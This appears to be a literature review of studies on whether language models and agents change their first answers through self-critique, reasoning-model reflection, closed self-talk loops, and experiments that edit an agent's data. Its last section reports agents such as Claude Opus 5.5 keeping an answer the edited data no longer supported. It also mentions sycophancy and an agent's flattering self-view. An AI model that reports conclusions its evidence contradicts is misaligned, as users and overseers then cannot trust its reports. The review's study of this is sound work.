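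In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, three rounds of Self-Refine ended with exactly the same accuracy as one direct attempt. On competition mathematics, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% with either method, although Self-Refine wrote nearly five times as much text. Voting with the same amount of computation scored 73.0%. Both Self-Refine and the direct attempt ran without random sampling, so they probably started from the same answers. Given five exact ties, it is more likely that very few answers changed between right and wrong than that repairs and new errors cancelled out each time. Self-Refine therefore probably did little more than elaborate on its first answers.

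Mirzaei also made a version of Reflexion that always retried, because the original never retried in some cases. This version scored the same as the single direct attempt in one case and up to 4 points lower in the other five.

Mirzaei's cleanest test separates producing an answer from recognising a correct one. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and then picked the one it judged best. He compared its pick with the most common answer among the same eight solutions, so the two methods differed only in how the answer was selected. The most common answer beat the model's pick by 5 to 17 points at the two smaller model sizes. At 7 billion parameters the gap was 1 to 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

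The gap narrowed because the larger model picked the majority answer more often. On school mathematics, the smallest model's pick differed from the majority answer on 30 of 150 questions, and the largest model's on 8. When they differed and exactly one was right, the model was right at most a third of the time. Since 8 disagreements are very few, the trend could change in larger models. The 7-billion-parameter result is also fragile. On competition mathematics, some methods hit the length limit before giving an answer, and when Mirzaei excluded those questions, letting the model choose scored 2.7 points higher than voting with equal compute.

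A critique at the end might come too late, after the model has committed to an approach. In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) tested critiques during the task instead. In a pilot study, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B each attempted ten problems from each of six areas, including software bugs, competition mathematics, household planning and questions about scientific papers. After every three steps, Huang prompted the model to go through a five-point checklist covering the state of the task, consistency, assumptions, direction and its next decision.

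Reflection changed the answer in one of 60 runs with Qwen and in none of 60 with Llama. Given so few runs, Qwen's true rate could be as high as about 9%. Of 100 reflection passages audited, 90 were formulaic statements that there were no issues and the work was on track. The models had plenty to correct, because ordinary step-by-step reasoning averaged 12.2% accuracy for Qwen and 17.8% for Llama on the full set of 300 problems from which the pilot drew.

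The Llama result is weaker evidence than it seems. The model largely ignored the checklist's format, and the extra text cut off a quarter of its runs before they finished, so the result can't show what careful reflection would achieve. Huang also uses the pilot to motivate a rival system, in which ordinary code outside the model checks the output and decides when to retry. Still, Qwen's passages look very much like the elaboration a sceptic would predict, and they appeared on tasks more varied than school mathematics.

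On the full 300 problems, Self-Refine averaged 13.4% across the two models, compared with 15.0% for step-by-step reasoning. Reflexion, which received feedback from the environment in this test, averaged 19.2%. These are single runs, and Reflexion had three attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. But it is consistent with the CorrectBench results, where Reflexion did better with external tools than without them on all six datasets in the table.

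### Reflection inside reasoning models

Reasoning models reflect without being prompted. They write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and often reach a result, write "wait" and go over it again. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this second look changes anything. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics datasets.

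Their method depends on finding every point where the model reached an answer. They split each chain into numbered lines and gave these, along with the problem, to a separate language model. It listed each line that stated an answer, or a value one trivial step away from it, such as a fraction when the problem asked for the sum of its numerator and denominator. A rule-based program then checked the answers, so the language model didn't have to solve the problem or judge correctness. They took the first candidate answer from the first listed line and counted everything after that line as reflection.

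Human reviewers accepted about 94% of the 426 extracted candidates they checked. Changing the extractor's model or instructions had little effect on where the first candidate appeared.

Kang and colleagues then compared each candidate with the next one in the same chain. In over 90% of cases, the model repeated the same answer, whether right or wrong. Most models changed a wrong answer to a right one in less than 2% of cases. Reflection used about 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised a model's average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

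These figures understate how well reflection repaired errors. Most first candidates were right, so reflection had nothing to repair in those chains. If a chain restates its answer five times after a single correction, it contributes five confirmations and one repair. A more direct measure is the accuracy gain as a share of the first candidates that were wrong. The next table gives this share for Qwen3-8B, the model with the largest average gain. The last column is a net figure, so it is reduced by any right answers that reflection changed to wrong ones.

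| Dataset | First candidate right | Final answer right | Net share of wrong first candidates repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (invitational competition) | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 (invitational competition) | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| AMC (entry-level competition) | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| Math500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |

On Math500, the easiest of the five benchmarks, reflection repaired about two-thirds of the remaining errors, while on AIME 2024 it repaired almost none. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the largest model, shows a similar contrast, with a net 67% of errors repaired on Math500 and 4% on AIME 2024. Some apparent repairs may be artifacts of the extractor mistaking an intermediate value for an answer. Only about 8% of Qwen3-8B's first candidates on Math500 were wrong, so even occasional mistakes of this kind could account for a good part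 of its apparent repairs there.

The models also reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers per chain on Math500 and 4.3 on the harder AIME 2024.

Stopping a chain of thought early tests more directly what reflection contributes. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer and end the reasoning there. Qwen3-8B then used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On AIME 2025 it fell by 5.8 points. The detector's mistakes probably explain some of the loss, but reflection seems to have added a few points.

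If reflection rarely changes an answer, it is unclear why models learn so much from chains full of it. To find out, Kang and colleagues selected chains that stated the correct answer more than six times and made six versions of each, cut after the first through sixth candidate answers. The model that had written the chain then finished the response. The six training sets each contained 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered about half as many problems as the set with the least.

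Kang and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on each set. With chains written by Qwen3-8B, training on the sixth-candidate set gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the first-candidate set. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. With chains from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, and corrections accounted for 1.15 of them. They suggest that the extra reflection exposes a model to more ways to solve the same problem.

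Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In two models compared before and after it, the accuracy of the first candidate answer rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

In their last training experiment, they tried to teach correction directly. For each of 6,000 problems, they had one chain that fixed a mistake and one that only confirmed a right answer. They built five training sets, in which the share of problems with a mistake-fixing chain ranged from none to all. The chance that a right candidate answer followed a wrong one didn't trend upward as that share grew, staying between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen. These models learned by imitating written examples, so the result doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning could teach correction by rewarding successful revision.

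### The influence of the first step

The opening of a reasoning chain may commit a model to an answer before the model states one. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, sampled 64 chains for each of 60 AIME questions and treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. They cut the chain at that point, made the model answer immediately, and compared that answer with the full chain's final answer. They excluded questions that a model always or never got right.

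For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the early answer was wrong. Across all questions, the correlation between a correct early answer and a correct final one was 0.60. Difficulty explains some of this, because the model tends to get both answers wrong on a hard question. Liao and colleagues therefore sorted the questions into three bands of difficulty. The gap was still 43% among the hardest and 33% among the easiest, though questions within a band also differ in difficulty.

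They reduced that problem by planting errors. They took the written conclusion of a correct solution, removed the sentences that revealed the answer, and inserted the rest as the model's first step, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they changed the correct answer by 1 or by 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. The model continued from there.

| Model | Final accuracy after a correct first step | Final accuracy after the altered first step |
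|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7 billion) | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

A small change in one number had a large effect. But both models recovered from the planted error in a sizeable minority of cases, without an outside signal or a prompt to look for a mistake. Qwen3-8B also often reached a wrong answer after correct working, so it wasn't simply copying its opening. The planted step was the end of a finished solution, which may be harder to doubt than an ordinary first idea.

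Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark that pairs questions with faulty first steps. Across eight open models, accuracy fell by at most 11.4% when the first step contained an error. This drop is much smaller than the 40% gap, which suggests that a good part of that gap arises because the questions are difficult, not because the first step misleads the model.

On GSM8K, *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that reasoning chains starting with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer than those starting with "To" or "First". The difference remained when each opening was forced on the same questions, so the first word has a causal effect on the length of the reasoning. But longer reasoning need not lead to a different answer.

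### When an early guess conflicts with the reasoning

The evidence so far suggests that models settle on an answer early. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied an even earlier answer, the one a model gives before any reasoning. To force an immediate reply, they inserted text that closed the reasoning section as soon as it opened. They collected 64 of these guesses per question and measured how far they were from the answer the model gave after normal reasoning.

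On three of their datasets, covering letter counting, logic and AIME 2024, Dang and colleagues split the questions in half by the distance between the model's guesses and its reasoned answers. Reasoning chains were 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger distance. Question difficulty could produce the same pattern, but the models took about equally long to reach their first answer whether or not it matched the guess, and the extra text came after that answer.

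One example is the question of how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". DeepSeek-R1's immediate answer is two. When it reasons, it spells out the word and correctly counts three, but then repeatedly expresses doubt and recounts.

Dang and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the guess causes the extra reflection. First, they deleted the question from the prompt once the model had reached an answer. The remaining reasoning became 31% to 53% shorter, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. However, deleting the question removes not only a reminder of the guess but also a legitimate reason to continue, because the model can no longer check its work against the question.

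In the second experiment, the researchers used training to change the guess itself. For each of 500 letter-counting questions where the guess had agreed with the reasoning, they trained the model on 50 rewordings of a false answer. For comparison, they trained it on false statements about other questions. Training on the false answer to the question itself increased average reasoning length from 356 to 455 tokens and reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%. On 500 questions where the original guess had been far off, training on the right answer shortened the reasoning from 601 to 412 tokens and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%.

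This is good evidence that a conflicting guess causes more reflection. But the guess's influence was limited, since the model still reached the right answer more than 80% of the time after being trained on a false one.

### How both findings can hold

Kang and colleagues measure whether later text changes the answer, while Dang and colleagues measure how much later text the model writes. In the strawberry example, the count of three conflicts with the guess of two, so the model keeps checking and gets three each time. Kang and colleagues' method would record these recounts as confirmations, and Dang and colleagues' as excess reflection.

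The two papers also start from different answers. Dang and colleagues start from a guess made before any reasoning, which models abandon very often. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right for only 3.3% of questions, while its accuracy after reasoning was 76.7%. Kang and colleagues start from the first answer that the reasoning produces, which models usually keep. On the same exam, the later DeepSeek-R1-0528's first answer was right 89.6% of the time, and its final answer 90.0%. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that nearly all the improvement comes before the reasoning produces its first answer.

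Conflict with a guess can't explain all reflection, though. Guesses are almost always wrong on AIME questions, so if conflict were the main cause, models should recheck most on those questions. But Kang and colleagues found more candidate answers per chain on Math500, which is easier. Dang and colleagues compared questions only within the same dataset, and they also saw some rechecking when the guess agreed with the reasoning. A model may have learned to check its answers routinely, with conflict making it check more.

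### What carries over to agents

The studies of reasoning models are only indirect evidence about agents, because a reasoning model's reflection is part of a single-turn answer. If an early candidate answer survives that reflection, there is some reason to expect that an agent would also keep it in later turns, but none of these studies tested this by giving the model later turns.

Whether the strong claim holds also depends on what the sceptic means by the first answer. If it is the guess a model makes without reasoning, the claim is false even without tools, because reasoning models routinely move away from that guess. These experiments don't refute the claim if the first answer is a reasoning model's normal reply, since that reply already includes the improvement from reasoning.

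The kind of task also limits the comparison. Most of these questions take minutes at most and have one right answer. An agent on a long project first commits to a method, a dataset or an interpretation of the user's request, and no rule-based checker can mark those choices right or wrong. Mirzaei points out that Self-Refine's designers meant it largely for open-ended writing, where a critique can improve many small things. After critiquing its answer to a mathematics problem, a model can only keep the answer or risk changing it. Majority voting, which beat self-critique in his tests, can't be used for a report or a design. Self-critique may do better there against the weaker alternatives that remain, such as picking a draft at random.

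Results from short chains are also hard to extend to long runs. In Kang and colleagues' training experiments, about 5% of wrong candidates were followed by a right one. If that rate stayed constant and right answers were never lost, 50 rounds of reconsideration would repair about 92% of errors. But in the transition model, the rate falls once the fixable errors are gone, and the AIME results suggest that many errors on hard problems can't be fixed this way. The chains averaged about two to nine candidates, which is too few to show whether the rate would hold or fall for an agent running for several days.

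Agents also usually receive outside signals, which most of these experiments deliberately withhold. The experiments most closely resemble an agent's final review before it hands in its work, when it rereads a report without running anything or looking anything up. The model then has the same information it had when it wrote the report, and judging by these experiments, the most likely result is a longer report with the same conclusion.

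## Simulations of models talking only to themselves or each other

Most self-critique experiments last a few rounds, but simulations can run for hundreds. After the opening prompt, the models get no outside signal and read little besides what they and other models have written. If models left alone tend to drift back to where they began, the drift should be easiest to see in these simulations.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran conversations between language models for up to 1,000 rounds. They report that the models kept using new words while the range of meanings narrowed, which they call semantic collapse.

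### Three copies of a model and no task

In the standard version, three copies of one model share a conversation. Each copy has a name and a prompt saying that it is in an "infinite space with no constraints or rules" and may do anything, alone or with others. The copies have no task, role or reward. They speak in random order each round, in messages of up to 200 tokens. A separate referee model picks out the messages that address the others, and the software delivers these to the other two copies. Each copy reads the recent conversation and older passages that the software retrieves from a memory containing only the conversation.

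Kong and colleagues deliberately set no topic, because a topic would itself keep the conversation from drifting. They ran GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 three times each, with 1,000 rounds per run.

To measure meaning, they used text embeddings. An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers (3,072 in this case), and passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If eᵢₜ stands for the text of run i in its t-th block of ten rounds, then

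distance within a run = 1 − cos(eᵢₜ, eᵢ₁)

distance between runs = the average of 1 − cos(eᵢₜ, eⱼₜ) over all pairs of runs i and j.

The distance within a run measures how far a conversation has moved from its opening, and the distance between runs measures how far apart separate conversations are at the same point.

As a check, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated the similarity of 200 pairs of passages without seeing the distances. Their ratings fell as distance rose, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. The measure seems to track meaning, at least as other language models judge it.

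### What narrowed

Conversations moved away from their openings early on, and then the distance levelled off. Over the last 500 rounds, the text was on average 0.192 away from the first ten rounds. In the second half of the runs, the distance grew by about 0.001 per 100 rounds, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The distance from the opening stopped growing but didn't shrink back towards zero, so this is a plateau rather than a return. A plateau alone doesn't show that a conversation narrowed, because the conversation could cover new ground while staying equally far from its start. Each block also contains thousands of words from three speakers, so a good deal of movement could average out.

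Kong and colleagues therefore used two further measures that don't refer to the opening. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct meanings a sample contains, as a share of the sample's size. In samples of equal length, it fell from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last third, a real but small drop. They also fitted a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together and doesn't use embeddings. By that measure, a block covered the equivalent of 2.4 topics in the first 100 rounds and 1.6 in the last 100. The number of topics fell in all 60 combinations of settings and random starts they tried, so the topic model gives the better evidence of narrowing.

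A running count of distinct words can never go down, and most of the growth in vocabulary is what any long text would show. Kong and colleagues compared the count with random draws from the same word frequencies. By round 500, the conversations had used 3,572 distinct words on average, compared with 3,382 expected from random draws. In the last 200 rounds, however, new words appeared at about twice the expected rate, even as the topics became fewer.

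### The comparison with Reddit

A distance of 0.192 means little without a reference point, so Kong and colleagues measured human discussions too. They took six questions from the forum r/AskReddit, gave each one to three-agent groups built from four different models, and compared 20,000 tokens of each group's conversation with 20,000 tokens of the human replies. Using windows of 200 tokens, the human discussions averaged 0.507 from their first window and the models 0.367. Human text was further from its start on all six questions. Its Vendi score was also more than twice as high, at 0.562 against 0.249. (These distances can't be set beside the 0.192, which comes from much longer blocks of text.)

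Unlike a closed loop, a Reddit thread keeps gaining new people, who bring experiences that the earlier commenters lacked. Kong and colleagues adjusted for the number of contributors, which lowered the gap in distance only from 0.140 to 0.126, but no adjustment can make an open thread of strangers equivalent to a closed group of three people.

They also compared the models' topic-free conversations with 2,000 Reddit threads, message by message. The second message was already at a distance of 0.690 from the first on Reddit, but only 0.283 among the models. By message 92 the figures were 0.748 and 0.458. The gap was there from the first reply and shrank as the conversations went on. Much of it probably arises because three copies of one model say similar things from the outset. This is good evidence that models are less varied than people, but not that a loop pulls them back.

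### Attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds with three runs per model and condition.

Raising the temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36, but its average distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02 within a run and from 0.45 to 0.02 between runs. The text at temperature 2 was often a jumble of word fragments in several languages. An embedding model probably represents such jumbles similarly, so the drop in distance is weak evidence about temperature within the usable range, where the effects were mixed.

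Six alternative sets of prompts did no better. One told the models to treat their memory as a blacklist of topics and styles to avoid. Others gave them distinct personalities, or the biographies of scholars such as Herbert Simon and Judea Pearl. Another created a research brainstorm with an explorer, a critic and a "branch keeper" assigned to stop ideas from merging. The brainstorm significantly reduced movement within runs for two of the four models, but some of that reduction came from the models staying on topic, because every run had the same subject.

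Removing the long-term memory lowered both distances for GPT-4-mini, the only model tested. This counts against the idea that old text in memory keeps a conversation from changing. A retrieval method designed to recall more varied memories didn't reliably help either.

The table gives the estimated change from the standard condition for several other interventions. An asterisk marks a change that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests.

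| Intervention | Model | Change within runs | Change between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models in one conversation | GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4 | −0.011 | −0.086* |
| "Uncensored" model | Cydonia-24B | −0.038 | −0.106* |
| "Uncensored" model | Noromaid-20B | +0.012 | +0.098 |
| Steering against sycophancy | Llama-3-8B | +0.022 | +0.010 |
| Penalty on words that echo recent messages | Llama-3-8B | −0.034 | −0.106* |
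| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | GPT-4-mini | +0.052 | −0.017 |
| Reinforcement learning for diversity | Qwen-7B | +0.403* | +0.259* |

Two of these tests examined popular explanations. One explanation is that safety training makes models bland, in which case versions with weaker safety training should range more widely. Kong and colleagues tried two such versions, both made by the community, and found no reliable gain. But they compared these versions with other models rather than with the same models before their safety training was weakened, so the test is rough.

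The other possible cause was sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking. The researchers found a direction in Llama-3-8B's internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and pushed the model toward disagreement as it wrote. This cut a measure of sycophancy by 58%. The altered model wouldn't give a plain yes when asked whether 2 + 2 = 4, but its conversations were no more varied. Excessive agreement is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, at least in that small model.

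Reinforcement learning produced the only significant gains. The researchers rewarded Qwen-7B for messages that differed in meaning from recent messages, the early conversation and the other agents' messages. In the main text, they report one significant gain, in the distance between runs, but they don't call it a remedy because the model had stopped making sense. One run repeated variations on "next step" in English and Chinese, and another repeated scraps of mathematical language. The runs were far apart because each repeated different nonsense.

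The supplement also reports the large gain within runs shown in the table. Almost all of it came from a jump at the start. When the researchers measured from the second block of ten rounds instead of the first, the gain shrank to 0.094 and was no longer significant.

Kong and colleagues conclude that no intervention reliably restored coherent variety. Their data support that conclusion but don't show that none of the interventions works. The blacklist prompt raised GPT-4-mini's distance within runs by 0.089, from a standard value of about 0.12. Running Phi-4 in a different agent framework, AutoGen, raised it by 0.200, from about 0.17. Neither increase was statistically significant, but with three runs per condition, the study could easily miss effects of that size.

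### One model on its own

The same pattern appeared without conversation when Kong and colleagues ran a single model that read only its own earlier output. Its text moved away from the opening at first, then more slowly. Its vocabulary stayed small, so a reader would notice the repetition sooner than in a three-way conversation, where a steady supply of new words can hide it.

The researchers suggest self-conditioning as a possible cause. They replayed transcripts through Llama-3-8B and examined its induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it then. In 759 places where a token had a usual successor in the conversation, the model ranked that successor first 61% of the time, showing that it was copying earlier patterns. But the researchers measured the heads without disabling them, so they can't say how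 much of the narrowing the heads cause.

### Where loops settle

In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state or region that a process settles into. The evidence suggests that model conversations settle into one of several attractors, depending on the model, the instructions and how the run began.

Kong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the five models from short conversations, then applied it to the 1,000-round runs. It identified the right model in 97% of all rounds and 99% of the last 200, so the models didn't merge into one style, whatever narrowing took place.

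Separate runs of the same model also stayed apart. At temperature 0, Phi-4's conversations were an average distance of 0.15 from their own openings and 0.45 from each other. For GPT-4-mini, the distances were 0.11 and 0.27. A model at temperature 0 always picks the most probable token, so the runs differed mainly in the random names given to the agents. That small difference sent the conversations in different directions. This looks much more like staying close to the opening than drifting towards the model's usual answer.

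A conversation between models can also settle far from where it began. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B continue each other's text for 25 turns, adding up to 50 tokens at a time. Both were base versions, which are not trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The 50 opening sentences came from sources such as Wikipedia, news articles and novels. In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models started repeating themselves and usually continued to do so until the end.

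One conversation began with a remark about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a list of local places the speaker likes to go, including the grocery store, the pharmacy and the post office. The models got stuck on a subject unrelated to the opening. Some of the 15 conversations that didn't get stuck jumped abruptly to computer code or lists of numbers. Because these were old base models with no instructions, this is mainly evidence about how raw text prediction can degenerate, and current agents are set up very differently.

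Instructions can decide whether a loop settles at all. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rewrites one sentence 50 times, reading only the latest version each time:

aₜ₊₁ = LLM(P(aₜ))

Here aₜ is the current sentence and P is a fixed prompt that wraps around it. Both of Tacheny's loops started from the same sentence about music connecting people. Under one prompt, the model had to write a slightly more fluent version with exactly the same meaning. Under the other, it had to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

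| Prompt | Similarity to the previous sentence | Similarity to the original | Stable clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it more fluent, keep the meaning | above 0.85 | about 0.75 | yes |
| Summarise, then negate | below 0.5 | below 0.2 | none |

These similarities use a scale that Tacheny calibrated to human judgments, so they aren't comparable with Kong and colleagues' distances. The result is hardly surprising, since the model kept the meaning when told to and moved away from it when told to reverse it. It also rests on one sentence and one small model. But a single loop that keeps moving is enough to show that looping alone doesn't guarantee convergence.

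Two differences may explain why a prompt worked here when Kong and colleagues' blacklist prompt didn't reliably work. Tacheny's model saw only its last sentence and had a precise instruction to overturn it, whereas Kong and colleagues' agents saw a long shared history and had a general request to be different. No experiment has separated the effects of history and instruction. The negating loop's constant change isn't correction, because the model replaces a true sentence as readily as a false one.

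### Agents with tools but no task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) describes the simulation here that is closest to a real agent. Szeider gave agents a memory they could write to and search, a way to message a human operator, and a prompt saying they had no external task and could do what they wanted. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, which opened the next cycle. Szeider ran each of six models three times, for ten cycles per run.

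Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three kinds of behavior. In seven, the agent invented a project and worked on it. In four, it ran experiments on its own behavior, and in seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All three runs of GPT-5 and all three of o3 were projects, and all three of Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophy. Grok 4 did something different each time. Most of the models ran at very low temperatures, which could make repeated runs more consistent, although Grok 4's runs differed even at temperature 0.

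Some models do have a favourite kind of activity, but their work could still develop within it. One o3 agent started with how ants forage and came up with a "negative pheromone" that would mark bad routes. It wrote an algorithm based on the idea, analysed a small version mathematically and drafted a program to test it. The agent couldn't run code, so in the last cycle it traced the program by hand and listed four bugs, including a possible division by zero.

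That looks like self-correction without any outside signal, which the strong claim rules out. But it is a single case, and nobody ran the program, so it is unclear whether the four bugs were real or whether the agent missed worse ones. The run also ended before the agent made the fixes it had planned.

In one run, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its memory instead, noted that the prediction had failed, and made a broader one for the following cycle. Its log gave it a little real feedback by showing what it had done, but the agent changed only its prediction and kept the same project and the same flattering view of its self-awareness.

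### Near the opening is not back to the first answer

None of these studies compares the end of a loop with a single-turn answer. Kong and colleagues use the first ten rounds as their baseline, and in those rounds three agents exchange dozens of messages. The conversation could stay close to that opening even if the opening was unusual for the model. To test the sceptic's claim, researchers would need to check whether late text moves towards the model's high-probability answers. Kong and colleagues' runs with different starting names suggest that it mostly doesn't.

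Most of these loops also contain nothing to correct. A conversation in an "infinite space" has no right answer, so no one can say whether the models should have changed direction. Even if there were an answer, embedding distance would be a poor measure of correction. An agent that changes the final figure in a long report from 40 to 14 may have fixed a serious error, but the report's embedding would hardly change. Wandering from accounting to astronomy would change it a lot without fixing anything. When there is a task, the user usually wants the agent to stay on the subject.

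The lack of an outside signal matters even more. Only one of Kong and colleagues' interventions brought in outside text during a run, and that text was deliberately irrelevant. The unrelated passages diverted the conversation for a while, but they never entered the agents' memory and gave the models no reason to change course permanently. A failed test, by contrast, bears directly on the work and stays in the transcript. Kong and colleagues say their experiments don't test whether such systems can produce new knowledge, and they call for research on the effects of human input and outside data.

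### What carries over to working agents

These simulations are most relevant to the parts of a project where agents have only their own text to work from, such as choosing a research question or debating hypotheses as a group before anyone runs an experiment. In those phases, adding more copies of a model or telling them to be original seems to do little to prevent a narrow range of ideas. Mixing models from different companies didn't help in Kong and colleagues' test either, though they tried only one combination. Some research agents do narrow their plans in real projects, but those agents are also trying to improve their scores and using tools that shape their choices, so the cause may be different.

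The simulations provide very little evidence about an agent that runs its code every few minutes and reads the results.

The most useful practical hint is that starting again should produce more variety than continuing, if a conversation stays closer to its own opening than to other conversations by the same model. Cai and colleagues' results with programming agents also suggest this, because different runs mostly stayed within separate groups of related ideas.

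## Experiments that change the evidence an agent receives

Unlike the closed loops in those simulations, a working agent receives search results, file contents and program output. Observing the agent isn't enough to tell whether this evidence changes its conclusion, because an agent that already knows the answer can run a sound analysis and then report what it would have said anyway. Several groups have therefore edited the evidence, kept the question and the agent the same, and checked whether the answer changed.

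### Why one run can't settle it

Even a complete record of an agent's work on some data cannot, in principle, show how the agent would respond if the data changed. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) includes a proposition that, for any such record, two agents could have produced the same commands, outputs and final answer and still respond differently to changed data.

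The proof constructs two agents that run the same analysis on the original data and answer C. When given an edited file that supports D, one switches to D and the other stays with C. A grader that has seen only the original runs has identical records for both agents, so it must give them the same score, although only one uses the data. Reading the agents' written reasoning doesn't help, since it is part of those records.

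We can still infer some things from a log, though not with certainty. If an agent never opens the data file in the log, that is good evidence that it didn't use the file. But a log that looks careful and ends in a correct answer doesn't settle whether the agent used the file, even though people are most inclined to trust such logs.

### Withdrawing and reversing the data

Zhang and Li took their main questions from BAISBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions based on the conclusions of published single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in individual cells. Each question comes with the study's data. They kept the questions that a single statistic can decide, such as which cell type has the highest average activity of a given gene. After they dropped four whose data didn't support the official answer, 18 of the 193 questions remained.

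For each question, Zhang and Li prepared several versions of the data. In one, they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed identifiers, which shouldn't affect the answer. In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence for the correct option, for example by deleting the relevant gene. In the reversed version, they changed the data to support a different option, for example by swapping two genes' values. They chose the deciding statistic in advance and recomputed it on every edited file, so they knew which option, if any, each version supported.

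The researchers also had to hide the edits. During development, one agent found an old file name in a compressed file's header and worked out that two files had been swapped, so the researchers rewrote every file, including the originals, with the same program.

Their main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, is the share of runs that meet three conditions. The agent answers correctly on the original data. On the withdrawn data it either changes its answer or states that the data can't decide. On the reversed data it gives the newly supported answer. If a(E), a(W) and a(R) are the answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data, then

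EGA = Pr[ a(E) = c and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(R) = c′ ],

where c is the official answer, c′ is the option that the reversed data support, and flag(W) means that the agent stated that the withdrawn data don't support an answer.

### The PECAM1 question

One question is which of four genes, PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7, "was used to identify endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon". Endothelial cells line blood vessels. The deciding statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 scores highest on the original data and is the official answer.

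Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the file. They reversed it by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, which gave PAX7 the endothelial pattern. Six agents made 16 runs on each version, and they answered PECAM1 in all 16 runs on the original data.

| Runs | Answer with PECAM1 deleted | Answer with the genes swapped | Evidence-grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1, flagged as unsupported | PAX7 | yes |
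| 2 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | PECAM1, rated as partly supported | PAX7 | no |
| 11 (all the others) | PECAM1, rated as partly supported | PECAM1 | no |

Accuracy on this question is 16 out of 16, but evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose it as "the only option left". The agent received and understood the contrary observation but did not change its answer.

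The two GPT-5.6 Terra runs are harder to judge. They followed the swapped data, so they were clearly reading the file. They fail the test only because they still picked PECAM1 when it was missing, which anyone could do by recognising the other three genes as markers of other cells. Ruling out the alternatives is a legitimate way to answer a multiple-choice question, but the measure counts it as a failure. The swapped data are the better test of whether agents can abandon their first answer.

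### How often the answers followed the data

The Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time with only the question and a short background text. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. The table gives each agent's results. Biomni is a separate scaffold for biomedical research, running Claude Sonnet 5.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed data | Credit for the original answer after reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
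|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 33% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 41% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 15% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 28% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 31% | 35% |
| Biomni | 100% | not run | 67% | 28% | 39% |

Random variation can't explain much of this. Shuffling the data left the Claude agents' answers unchanged 98% of the time, which is how often two runs on the same file agreed.

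After a reversal, the Claude agents followed the new evidence in 61% of runs, kept the original answer in 30%, and gave a third answer or none in the rest. This is one of the more direct tests of the sceptic's claim so far, because the run without data is close to a single-turn answer. The results contradict the strong form of the claim, since even on questions where the agent had given the official answer without any data, it moved to the newly supported option 62% of the time. They fit the weak form better, because agents that had the evidence and could analyse it still returned to what they already believed in nearly a third of cases.

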